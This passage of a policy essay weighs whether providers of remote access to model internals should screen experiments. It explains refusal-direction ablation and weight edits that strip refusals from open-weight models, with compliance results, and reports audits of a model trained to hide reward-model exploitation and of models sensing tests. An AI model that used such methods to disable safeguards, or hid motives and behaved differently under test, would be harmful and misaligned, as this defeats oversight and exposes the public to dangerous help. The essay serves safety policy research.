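# Should providers of access to model internals screen experiments that could disable safeguards?

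## Access to model internals and how an experiment can disable a safeguard

An internals provider is an organisation that runs an artificial intelligence (AI) model on its own computers and lets other people read or change the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Researchers use this access to study how models work and why they fail. Some of their experiments also disable a safeguard, which is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A provider must therefore decide whether to screen experiments, which means checking proposals before they run and rejecting some. It can also let some users do more than others (tiered access) or examine the records afterwards (post-hoc audit). How much any of these measures would achieve depends on what the access includes and how an experiment disables a safeguard.

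### Weights, activations, gradients and refusals

A language model takes in a text and computes a score for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each computation consists of a huge number of multiplications and additions, done in successive stages. The model multiplies by numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. The intermediate results are called activations, and they differ from input to input. The weights and activations make up the model's internals.

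A toy model with one input and two weights, 3 and 0.5, shows the difference. An input of 2 gives an activation of 6 (2 times 3) and an output of 3 (6 times 0.5). A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one of these numbers changes slightly. Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.1 raises the output from 3 to 3.1, so the gradient for that weight is 1. Training computes such gradients for every weight and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the output. If someone instead overwrites the activation during the run, changing it from 6 to 10, the output becomes 5, although the input and both weights are unchanged.

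After its first round of training, a model will continue any text, including harmful text. Developers then train it further on conversations so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones. This refusal training adjusts the same weights that store the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so developers have no separate refusal component to protect. Other safeguards are outside the model. A common one is a filter, often a second model, that checks the answer before the user sees it. An experiment on the first model's activations does not affect this filter.

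### Forms of access, from reading to holding

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a paper on outside testing, sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends text and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probability of each word. White-box access is full access, including gradients and further training. This scale is too coarse for a provider's policy because further training appears under both grey-box and white-box access, and "access to activations" can mean reading them or overwriting them, which are very different powers. A policy would do better to divide access into five forms, in rough order of power.

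Reading activations is the mildest form of access. A researcher can check, for example, whether the activations for a dangerous request differ from those for an innocent one before the model has produced a word. Reading doesn't change the model's behaviour, but the researcher can apply what they learn from one copy of a model to any other copy.

Researchers can test whether an activation affects a model's answer by overwriting it during a run. If the answer changes, the activation mattered, and if the answer stays the same, it probably didn't. The change lasts only for that run, but a change of this kind is enough to switch off refusals.

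Gradients come next. A researcher who can read them can compute which small change would affect the output most, instead of relying on trial and error. One family of attacks uses gradients to search for strings of characters that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. Gradients rank above the ability to overwrite a model's internals because they guide every other kind of change, especially training. This ranking is debatable, since a gradient alters nothing by itself, and someone who only wants to remove refusals would rather be able to overwrite the internals.

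Fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples. This changes the model's weights, so the effects persist across conversations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which fine-tuning weakened refusals even though the training examples were harmless. A provider that inspects only the examples will miss such cases.

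Anyone who holds a model's weights can do all of this unobserved on private hardware. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, while a closed model's weights stay with its developer. Once weights are published, they can't be recalled. For example, people used the published weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce sexual imagery of children. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, the computer scientist David Bau (2024) notes that so many copies were in circulation that the company had no practical way to reverse the damage.

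### One experiment through NDIF

Bau's memo proposes a middle way between closed models and published weights, in which researchers can probe and modify a model without holding a copy of it. Bau directs the project that came out of this idea, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, a team at Northeastern University in Boston develops it, and Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, provides the computing capacity. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free software library from the same team.

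Such services exist mainly because large models need more memory than most researchers have. Loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of graphics-processor memory, according to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), and few university groups own that much. The paper also reviews 184 papers on the inner workings of models. Of those that appeared after February 2023, 60.6 per cent still used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which blind guessing earns 25 per cent, so much of this research studied models too weak for practical use.

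The team illustrates NNsight with a harmless experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights. The researcher has the model continue the text "The truth is the" to see what happens when three particular neurons, each a single position in the list of activations, take a high value.

The researcher writes about a dozen lines of ordinary Python. The three essential lines specify the location in the model, set the three neurons to a fixed number and mark the model's output for saving. One setting determines whether the experiment runs on the researcher's own machine or at NDIF.

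NNsight records those lines instead of running them immediately. The record, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph, lists the operations and the places where each one takes a value out of the model's computation or puts one back. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as structured text, along with the input. No weights are sent in either direction, and the researcher's computer holds only an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts.

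At NDIF, a front-end server passes the request to the machines that already have the model loaded. If a very large model is split across several machines, each one receives the whole graph and handles its own slice of the weights. The model starts running normally on the input of about five words. When it reaches the three neurons, the server overwrites their values, and the rest of the computation uses the altered values.

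The researcher's computer retrieves only the values marked for saving, in this case the scores for every possible next word, and finds the highest. Forcing the three neurons to high values makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". The model is unchanged for the next user.

This experiment is harmless, but one that removes a model's refusals also reads some activations and writes others back, and it reaches the server as the same kind of graph. NNsight supports gradients, weight edits and training loops too, so within a session it covers the first four forms of access.

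NDIF places some limits on its users. One user's changes cannot disturb another's run, and users work with a copy of the weights instead of the shared original. They also need permission from the model's developer, which they obtain through Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their models. According to Bau's memo, any closed models that join would have a cap on outgoing data so tight that copying out a very large model would take the combined bandwidth of all users for many months or years. These measures protect other users and the model's owner, but none of them addresses the purpose of an experiment. In a short ethics statement, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that this kind of transparency may enable abuse of large models, and they urge users to act responsibly.

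### Who may use NDIF, and who else provides access

The models on offer are all open-weight. NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, shows Llama 3.1 405B, which is the largest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J, and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF loads other models on request. Its *Get Started* page adds several DeepSeek-R1 models from China, offers a free access key and describes all the models as open for public use. The questions and answers on NDIF's *The Fabric* page are stricter. They limit the publicly funded computers to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator and who create an account through CILogin, a sign-in service for researchers. The first statement may be about the models and the second about the computers, but an applicant in Brazil, for example, could not tell from the two pages whether to apply.

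Once users have access, NDIF asks them to cite its paper and to send an email when they publish. Neither page contains a rule on experiments that weaken a model's refusals.

The server software is also public, so others can set up their own fabric, as a group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany did in the spring of 2025. For a six-week pilot, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025, *eDIF*) received 29 applications and chose 16 researchers in seven countries. They considered European affiliation, a clear focus on the inner workings of models, motivation, expertise, and whether the proposed experiments would fit on eight graphics processors. The criteria they list do not include safeguards. The pilot is still informative for anyone considering a check, because people read proposals before granting access. A small team can read 29 proposals, but by late June the server was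 receiving more than 700 requests in a single day, or over 40 per participant, which is too many for such a team to read by hand.

Commercial interpretability services sell a more finished product. Goodfire built Ember, which lets customers turn recognisable concepts inside a model up or down, though Goodfire first removed those it associates with harmful content. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, lets visitors explore and steer model internals in a browser. Fine-tuning services let customers change the weights instead. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* allow customers to train hosted models on their own data and download the result. Closed laboratories mostly keep internals to themselves. Anthropic has had a remote-inspection system, Garçon, for in-house research since at least 2021, but most outside evaluations still rely on black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*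 (2026).

### Removing the refusal direction

The activations at any one moment form a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers have found that many concepts, including sentiment, humour and truth, correspond to directions in this space. A refusal direction is the direction that accompanies a model's refusals and, in many models, largely controls them.

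Refusal-direction ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along the refusal direction and leaves the rest alone. Similarly, if a place's position on a map is given as kilometres east and kilometres north, erasing the second number leaves the first intact. After ablation, the model can still represent the topic of the request, the language and the facts it would need for an answer, but the component that would have led to a refusal is missing. Despite the name, it is uncertain what this component represents. Arditi and colleagues note that it might stand for something like "harm" or "danger", or have no simple description.

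Their 2024 study made the technique widely known. It covered 13 open-weight chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights, and tested them on 100 harmful instructions from a public benchmark called JailbreakBench. The models refused nearly all of the instructions before they were modified. Removing the refusal direction lowered refusal rates across the 13 models, which gave harmful answers instead. The team searched each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", a crude test that doesn't distinguish harmful answers from gibberish, and also used a separate model to classify whether the content was unsafe.

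The reverse experiment makes the causal claim much stronger. When the researchers added the direction during 100 harmless requests, models began to refuse those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Instead of ablating during each run, an experimenter can edit the model's weights once, which produces the same behaviour permanently. Arditi and colleagues tested this version on a second benchmark of 159 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests for which an automatic judge found that the model had given the harmful help. The system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before every conversation.

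| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed, system prompt present | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

Qwen 7B's harmful answers rose from about 11 in 159 to about 126. Meta's system prompt prevented most harmful answers from Llama-2, but the last column shows that many more appeared without it. A person with access to the internals usually controls the input and can leave the system prompt out. A provider could in principle fix the system prompt on its own server. These results suggest that this would have substantially reduced harmful answers from Llama-2 but not from Qwen.

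The edit had little effect on the models' other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU after the edit against 79.9 before, and 90.8 against 91.2 on a set of school mathematics problems. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on it, perhaps because its questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes and so come close to what models refuse. The whole procedure cost less than five dollars of computing for a model with 70 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues argued that their method made misuse only marginally easier, because people could already strip refusals from downloadable models by fine-tuning. They also called the work an existence proof and warned that it might not carry over to larger or proprietary models.

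### Reasoning models and the parts of refusal

The 13 models from 2024 started their answers immediately, whereas reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply. Ablation works less well on reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested it on four open-weight reasoning models with roughly 7 to 20 billion weights. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but less reliably than in the older chat models. Their scores on benign reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent in relative terms, which would reduce a score of 80 to between 76 and 56.

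The other half of the study points to a likely reason. The researchers took 1,946 prompts, had each model write five separate chains of thought for each prompt, and then drew five answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain of thought agreed with each other far more than answers that shared only a prompt. If the model had settled on refusing before it began to reason, the choice of chain would have made no difference, so part of the decision takes shape during the reasoning, which leaves a single edit to the activations with more to undo.

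It is harder to say how much this protects anyone. Two of the four models are small ones trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, with no documented safety training of their own. But compliance also rose in gpt-oss-20B, which NDIF hosts and which had the most deliberate safety training of the four, having learned to reason about written safety rules before answering. The loss of performance makes the altered model less useful to someone who wants competent help with a crime, but it also makes the model a poorer stand-in for the original in a safety study.

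A single direction has also turned out to be too simple an explanation of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied refusals of dangerous requests as well as refusals for other reasons, such as an incomplete question, a task outside the model's abilities, or a user who assumes the model has a body. They derived a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one of their three models, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest.

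On this evidence, refusal has a common core and several specialised components that shape the style of the answer. An attacker still needs to remove only one direction to disable the safeguard. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction derived from safety refusals, refusals of harmful requests collapsed as before. Non-safety refusals, such as declining to guess at an incomplete question, survived at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but they do not protect against harmful requests. A direction derived from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals broadly.

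Their three models had seven to nine billion weights each. The largest model with a measured result in the three studies had 72 billion weights, less than a fifth the size of the largest model NDIF lists.

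## What safety research gains from these experiments and what a misuser gains

Researchers who disable a model's safeguards or open its internals are usually measuring dangerous capabilities, testing how easily a safeguard fails, building monitors, or auditing the model for hidden behaviour. Capability measurements and safeguard tests often require a model that no longer refuses. Monitoring and auditing mostly require access to activations and can leave the refusals in place. A rule against disabling safeguards would therefore hinder capability measurements and safeguard tests far more than monitoring and auditing.

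### Capabilities, safeguards and monitors

Refusals can hide what a model can do. Suppose a model faces 100 hacking tasks, refuses 30 and solves 50 of the other 70. It scores 50 per cent, but if it could solve the refused tasks at the same rate, it would score about 71 per cent without refusals. A developer who trusts the lower figure may release a model that is more dangerous than the tests suggested, because a misuser who gets past the refusals can use its full ability.

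The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered a mild form of this problem in mid-2026. In its tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). The testers repeated the refused tasks a few times and the model complied. If a model refuses more firmly, testers need a version of it with the refusals removed.

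Ablation is an imperfect way to get one, since it can make a reasoning model less capable. A loss of 30 per cent, the upper end of the typical range, would bring the 71 in the example back down to 50, and the tester would still underestimate the model's ability, this time because of the damage. A helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, avoids this damage. Only the developer can supply one for a closed model, and most people who work through an internals provider have to use ablation or fine-tuning instead.

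Someone has to try to make a safeguard fail to find out how easily it does. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe the access that each kind of test needs. In one kind, an evaluator measures a model's safety, fine-tunes the model and measures its safety again. Another uses gradients to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Such results matter most to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because publication can't be undone.

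They also allow comparisons between developers. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, succeeding between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so it had an interest in this result. However, AISI, which sells nothing, reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other open-weight models.

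A monitor is software that checks a model in use and flags possible problems. One common type is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. Tlaie and Farrell mention probes that estimate how often a model makes things up. A probe for harmful answers must be trained on examples of them, and a model that refuses harmful requests produces very few. Weakening the refusals is a quick way to collect more, although a probe trained on the edited model may do worse on the original because their activations differ.

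### Auditing for hidden behaviour

Some of a model's goals and habits may not show in its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Apollo Research's summary of joint work with several universities, argues that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell whether a model does the right thing for the right reason. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, acknowledged that companies fear theft of their weights and suggested secure rooms or software that lets evaluators run tests without copying anything.

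Anthropic's audits of its own models in 2026 provide some quantitative evidence for this argument. They used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds each NLA from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy writes a short description of an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation closely match the original, on the reasoning that a description good enough to rebuild an activation must contain much of its information.

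The score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − E/V, where E is the average squared error of the rebuilt activations and V is the average squared distance of the real activations from their mean. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Descriptions can be false even when the score is good, and they sometimes mention phrases that appear nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring words. They use the descriptions as a source of hypotheses, which they check by other means.

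One hypothesis led directly to a fix. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The team then searched for a cause and found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

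Another use was to find out whether a model recognises that it is in a safety test. If it does, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and the test will be misleading. Models sometimes write down this suspicion, but they can also represent it internally without mentioning it. The researchers sampled 50 words from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the description for any of those words showed signs of the suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced a suspicion. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular coding benchmark and under 1 per cent in conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

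These percentages work better for comparing tests than as absolute rates, because the choice of 50 words was arbitrary and the NLA picked up less awareness in one blackmail scenario than the model had openly expressed. The researchers therefore checked the readings causally by adding a direction to the model's activations, chosen to raise or lower its suspicion. The NLA's readings rose or fell as expected on all six tests they tried. This check overwrites activations, as refusal-direction ablation does, so a provider that banned all overwriting would block it too.

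Anthropic also measured whether NLAs help an auditor find a hidden motive planted in a model. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training had included documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. A Claude model acting as the auditor then had to identify the common cause of the odd behaviour.

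Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Another Claude model graded the audits, using a rubric that the team had extended to credit evidence from internals. When auditors could search the part of the training data that contained the fictitious study, ordinary text search worked so well that the NLA added nothing. NLAs therefore seem most useful to outsiders who have a model's internals but not its training data, as is normal for an internals provider's users.

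None of this work depended on removing refusals. Anthropic did it in-house on closed models, but it has released the code and trained NLAs for several open models, so outside researchers can do similar audits wherever they can read activations.

### Evaluator access under the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a formal commitment to provide access of this kind. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

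Signatories to the code promise to give evaluation teams adequate access to a model. Where appropriate, this includes its activations, its gradients and the scores it assigns to possible next words. It also includes the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Signatories also promise enough staff time to check whether refusals are artificially lowering capability estimates, and they promise to test their safeguards against attacks, including fine-tuning. The code thus treats a model with weakened safeguards as a normal evaluation tool.

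The commitment covers a helpful-only version "if it exists", so no developer has to build one. Independent outside evaluators should also receive adequate access, but a developer may do without them if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Qualified evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, technical skill, proper security and a willingness to keep secrets. A developer must also weigh the security risks of deeper access. It may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission if this would undermine the evaluation.

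All of this binds the developers who sign. It gives NDIF's users no right to a weakened model, and it is a poor precedent for open access because it reserves the deepest access for people with verified qualifications.

### Open-weight models and the private copy

A misuser benefits from an internals provider only to the extent that it serves them better than the alternatives. For an open-weight model, the obvious alternative is a private copy. One skilled person can edit a copy and supply it to many unskilled users.

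Hardware limits this substitute. In 2024 Bau said that most academics could not do research on a model with more than about 100 billion weights, even if the weights were public. The leading open-weight models are now far larger. SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 816 billion weights and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion. Both use only a small fraction of their weights for any one word, which saves computation, but all the weights still have to be in memory.

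Stored at one byte per weight, a compact format, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up about 1,600 gigabytes. A model with 754 billion weights runs in this format on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open-Source LLMs?*, a page from GMI Cloud, which rents out such chips. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion weights, needs less than half as much memory as the 754-billion-weight model. The gpt-oss-20B model on NDIF's list would need about 20 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end graphics card.

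A misuser can also pay a commercial host to fine-tune a large model. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) describes one such host, Fireworks AI, that offers fine-tuning on models with up to a trillion weights. The barrier has therefore moved from about 100 billion weights to somewhere near a trillion for anyone willing to pay, but it has moved much less for an academic who has no budget and wants to change activations inside a large model.

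Smaller models also gain the abilities of larger ones over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best performance from a year or less before. A misuser who wants last year's abilities may therefore not need a large model.

### Does a provider of open-weight models add to the risk?

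There is a strong case that hosted access to model internals adds very little to what a misuser can already do. The weights are public and ablation takes little compute, so a careful criminal would edit a copy on a private or rented machine rather than sign in to a university's service and send it a list of every operation.

Many misusers would not need access to a model's internals. Hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June 2026 how easily they could talk GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, out of its refusals, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Ordinary use is also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network, which processed 100 million tokens (words or word pieces), cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at list prices. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model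 Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as an admission that nobody can now limit AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users. On this view, screening at NDIF would do little to prevent misuse, because misusers can get the same abilities elsewhere.

Free hardware and ease of use matter to misusers for the same reasons they matter to scientists. NDIF advertises "free remote access to large-scale AI models for research". If published weights are of little use to academics who can't run them, the same is true for a bored student or a petty fraudster without the hardware. A provider therefore can't easily claim that free hosting greatly expands what researchers can do but makes no difference to anyone else.

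The reply is sound, but it applies to a fairly narrow group. A misuser who can't program will struggle to write an NNsight experiment and will find it easier to download a model that someone else has edited. A misuser with money will rent computing power. That leaves people who can program, can't pay, and want a model too large for their own computer. The size of this group is unknown. For a model like gpt-oss-20B, almost nobody is in it, and screening would achieve almost nothing. For a free service that offers a trillion-weight model and produces long answers, the group might be large enough to matter.

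Nearly all the evidence on both sides concerns hacking. AISI warns against generalizing from its results to other abilities, and a provider worried about biological weapons, for example, has much less evidence to rely on.

### How long a closed model lacks a substitute

If an internals provider hosted a closed model and let users ablate its refusals, a misuser might get something that was available nowhere else, because nobody outside the developer has a copy of the model to edit. Developers also control who may use their closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. When OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free use of its best models in July 2026, it did not include the weights. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reports that companies say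 withholding weights prevents misuse, while researchers say limited access hampers independent evaluation.

The advantage lasts until an open-weight model catches up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for the best open-weight models as of 3 December 2026, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow between releases. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so a provider that hosted an unreleased model should expect a longer gap.

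Open-weight models seem to lag closed models by longer in hacking than in general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months in general ability for the first months of 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis from October, found that GLM-5.3 hacked at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of 2025.

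The choice of test affects these figures. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what a misuser could do with a new problem. It is therefore reasonable to estimate that a misuser would be without a substitute for three to ten months, with hacking in the middle or upper part of that range.

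A delay of a few months can be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help, and restricted it to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues described strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, whose weights are available to everyone. Restricting the closed model delayed general access to these abilities, and the benefit was whatever the defenders fixed in the meantime. Screening experiments on a closed model would give defenders time in the same way.

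### The cost of each prevented attempt

The benefit of screening depends on how many misusers have a substitute, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a provider receives 10 misuse attempts and 300 legitimate projects a year. Screening stops 80 per cent of the attempts, or eight, and delays every legitimate project by three weeks, for a total of 900 project-weeks. Misusers who have a substitute use it instead, so if *s* is the share of attempts without a substitute, screening prevents only 8 × *s* attempts. The delay per prevented attempt is then 900 ÷ (8 × *s*) project-weeks.

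| Attempts with no substitute | Attempts really prevented per year | Project-weeks of delay per prevented attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.8 | 1,125 |
| 50 per cent | 4.0 | 225 |
| 90 per cent | 7.2 | 125 |

Screening takes up nine times as many project-weeks per prevented attempt in the top row as in the bottom one, although the reviewers do the same work. A provider of well-known open-weight models is probably near the top row, and one that always hosts the newest closed model is nearer the bottom. If the second provider instead kept a single closed model for two years, and an equivalent open-weight model appeared after six months, only a quarter of attempts spread evenly over the two years would occur before there was a substitute. Screening would then take up 450 project-weeks per prevented attempt.

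The calculation leaves out a lot. It treats substitutes as all or nothing, but a private copy may take a misuser several weeks to set up and may work less well. It assumes that reviewers stop the same proportion of misusers whether or not they have substitutes, but a skilled and patient attacker is more likely both to have a private copy and to write a convincing proposal. It omits the reviewers' time. Researchers can also do other work while they wait, so a project-week of delay is not a week of lost work, although some may give up and never apply.

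The most serious omission is the severity of the harm. Most attempts at misuse fail. If one in a hundred of the prevented attempts would have caused serious harm, preventing one such harm delays research by 112,500 project-weeks in the top row and 12,500 in the bottom row, or roughly 2,200 and 240 years spread over many projects. Neither delay is justified to stop someone from generating offensive stories.

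Some harms are far greater. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Screening at an internals provider could not have prevented this, because anyone can download GLM-5.3. The same ability in a closed model, months before any open-weight model had it, would have been more dangerous and harder for a misuser to find elsewhere. Screening might then have been worth even 12,500 project-weeks.

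## How the life sciences review dual-use research

Biologists already work under rules for reviewing experiments in advance. Dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, is common in their field. For example, a study of how a flu virus spreads can help someone design a vaccine or start an outbreak. The United States has rewritten its rules for such work several times since 2012. The versions differ in what triggers a review, who carries it out and at what stage. A provider of access to model internals that wants to screen experiments has to decide the same things.

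### From a list of experiments to a single policy

The rules for reviewing dual-use research go back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report from the US National Academies. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) trace the later policies to this report in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*. A committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen resistant to drugs or helping it spread more easily. The list defined experiments by their results and named no pathogens. The committee recommended that universities' existing biosafety committees review such experiments before they began and pass hard cases to a national committee, but the recommendations were not binding.

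The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could give advice but could not stop an experiment. Its main contribution was the idea of "dual use research of concern", a narrower class of work whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The federal government issued four policies after that.

| Policy | What triggered a review | Who reviewed, and when |
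|---|---|---|
| 2012 | One of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, together with one of seven effects | Funding agencies, for current and proposed projects |
| 2014 | The same list and effects | The researcher, then a committee at the institution, before and during the work |
| 2017 | An expected outcome: a pathogen enhanced so that it might cause a pandemic | A panel at the federal health department, after scientific peer review and before funding |
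| 2024 | A longer list with more effects, or the pandemic outcome | The researcher and the institution at the proposal stage, then the funding agency, with a further federal panel for pandemic cases |

The 2012 policy appeared a few months after news that two teams had made bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. It relied on agencies to check their own projects, and the 2014 policy moved the first check to the universities, which know the work better. Both policies covered only a list of agents, so a project with an unlisted agent needed no review, whatever its expected result. The list contained no coronavirus. The 2017 framework had no list, but it covered only the most extreme cases.

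The 2024 policy merged two overlapping systems that had been awkward to run. COGR, an association of research universities, analysed the policy's wider scope with the American Biological Safety Association. Universities especially wanted to see the plans of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the research concerned. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, the final rules were still narrower than an earlier proposal that many scientists feared would complicate work on cold viruses, and both a leading advocate of tighter rules and the American Society for Microbiology welcomed the final rules.

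In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day meeting of 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who had to apply the rules. The participants supported the policy's goals but complained of undefined terms and expected institutions to interpret the same rule differently. One said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". Part of the difficulty comes with any test based on outcomes, because predicting what an experiment will produce is harder than checking whether a pathogen is on a list.

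### The executive order of May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a new policy within 120 days. Gillum and colleagues describe the order as rescinding the 2024 policy, but the government did not formally replace that policy until July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research by its outcomes rather than by a list of agents. The definition covered work that changes an infectious agent or toxin by "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", and it listed seven outcomes that could bring a project under it. For the time being, the order called for a halt to funding instead of a review. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research and told grant holders to look for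 it in their current work. A University of Maine compliance page describes NIH's next step, in June, as ending its support for such projects by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspending the rest at least until the new policy was in place.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House science office approved on 20 July and released on 28 July. It bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life sciences research involving "entities of concern", meaning research in certain foreign countries or by certain institutions and individuals abroad. Research in other countries with weak oversight can still receive money after a risk assessment.

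A project is dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine
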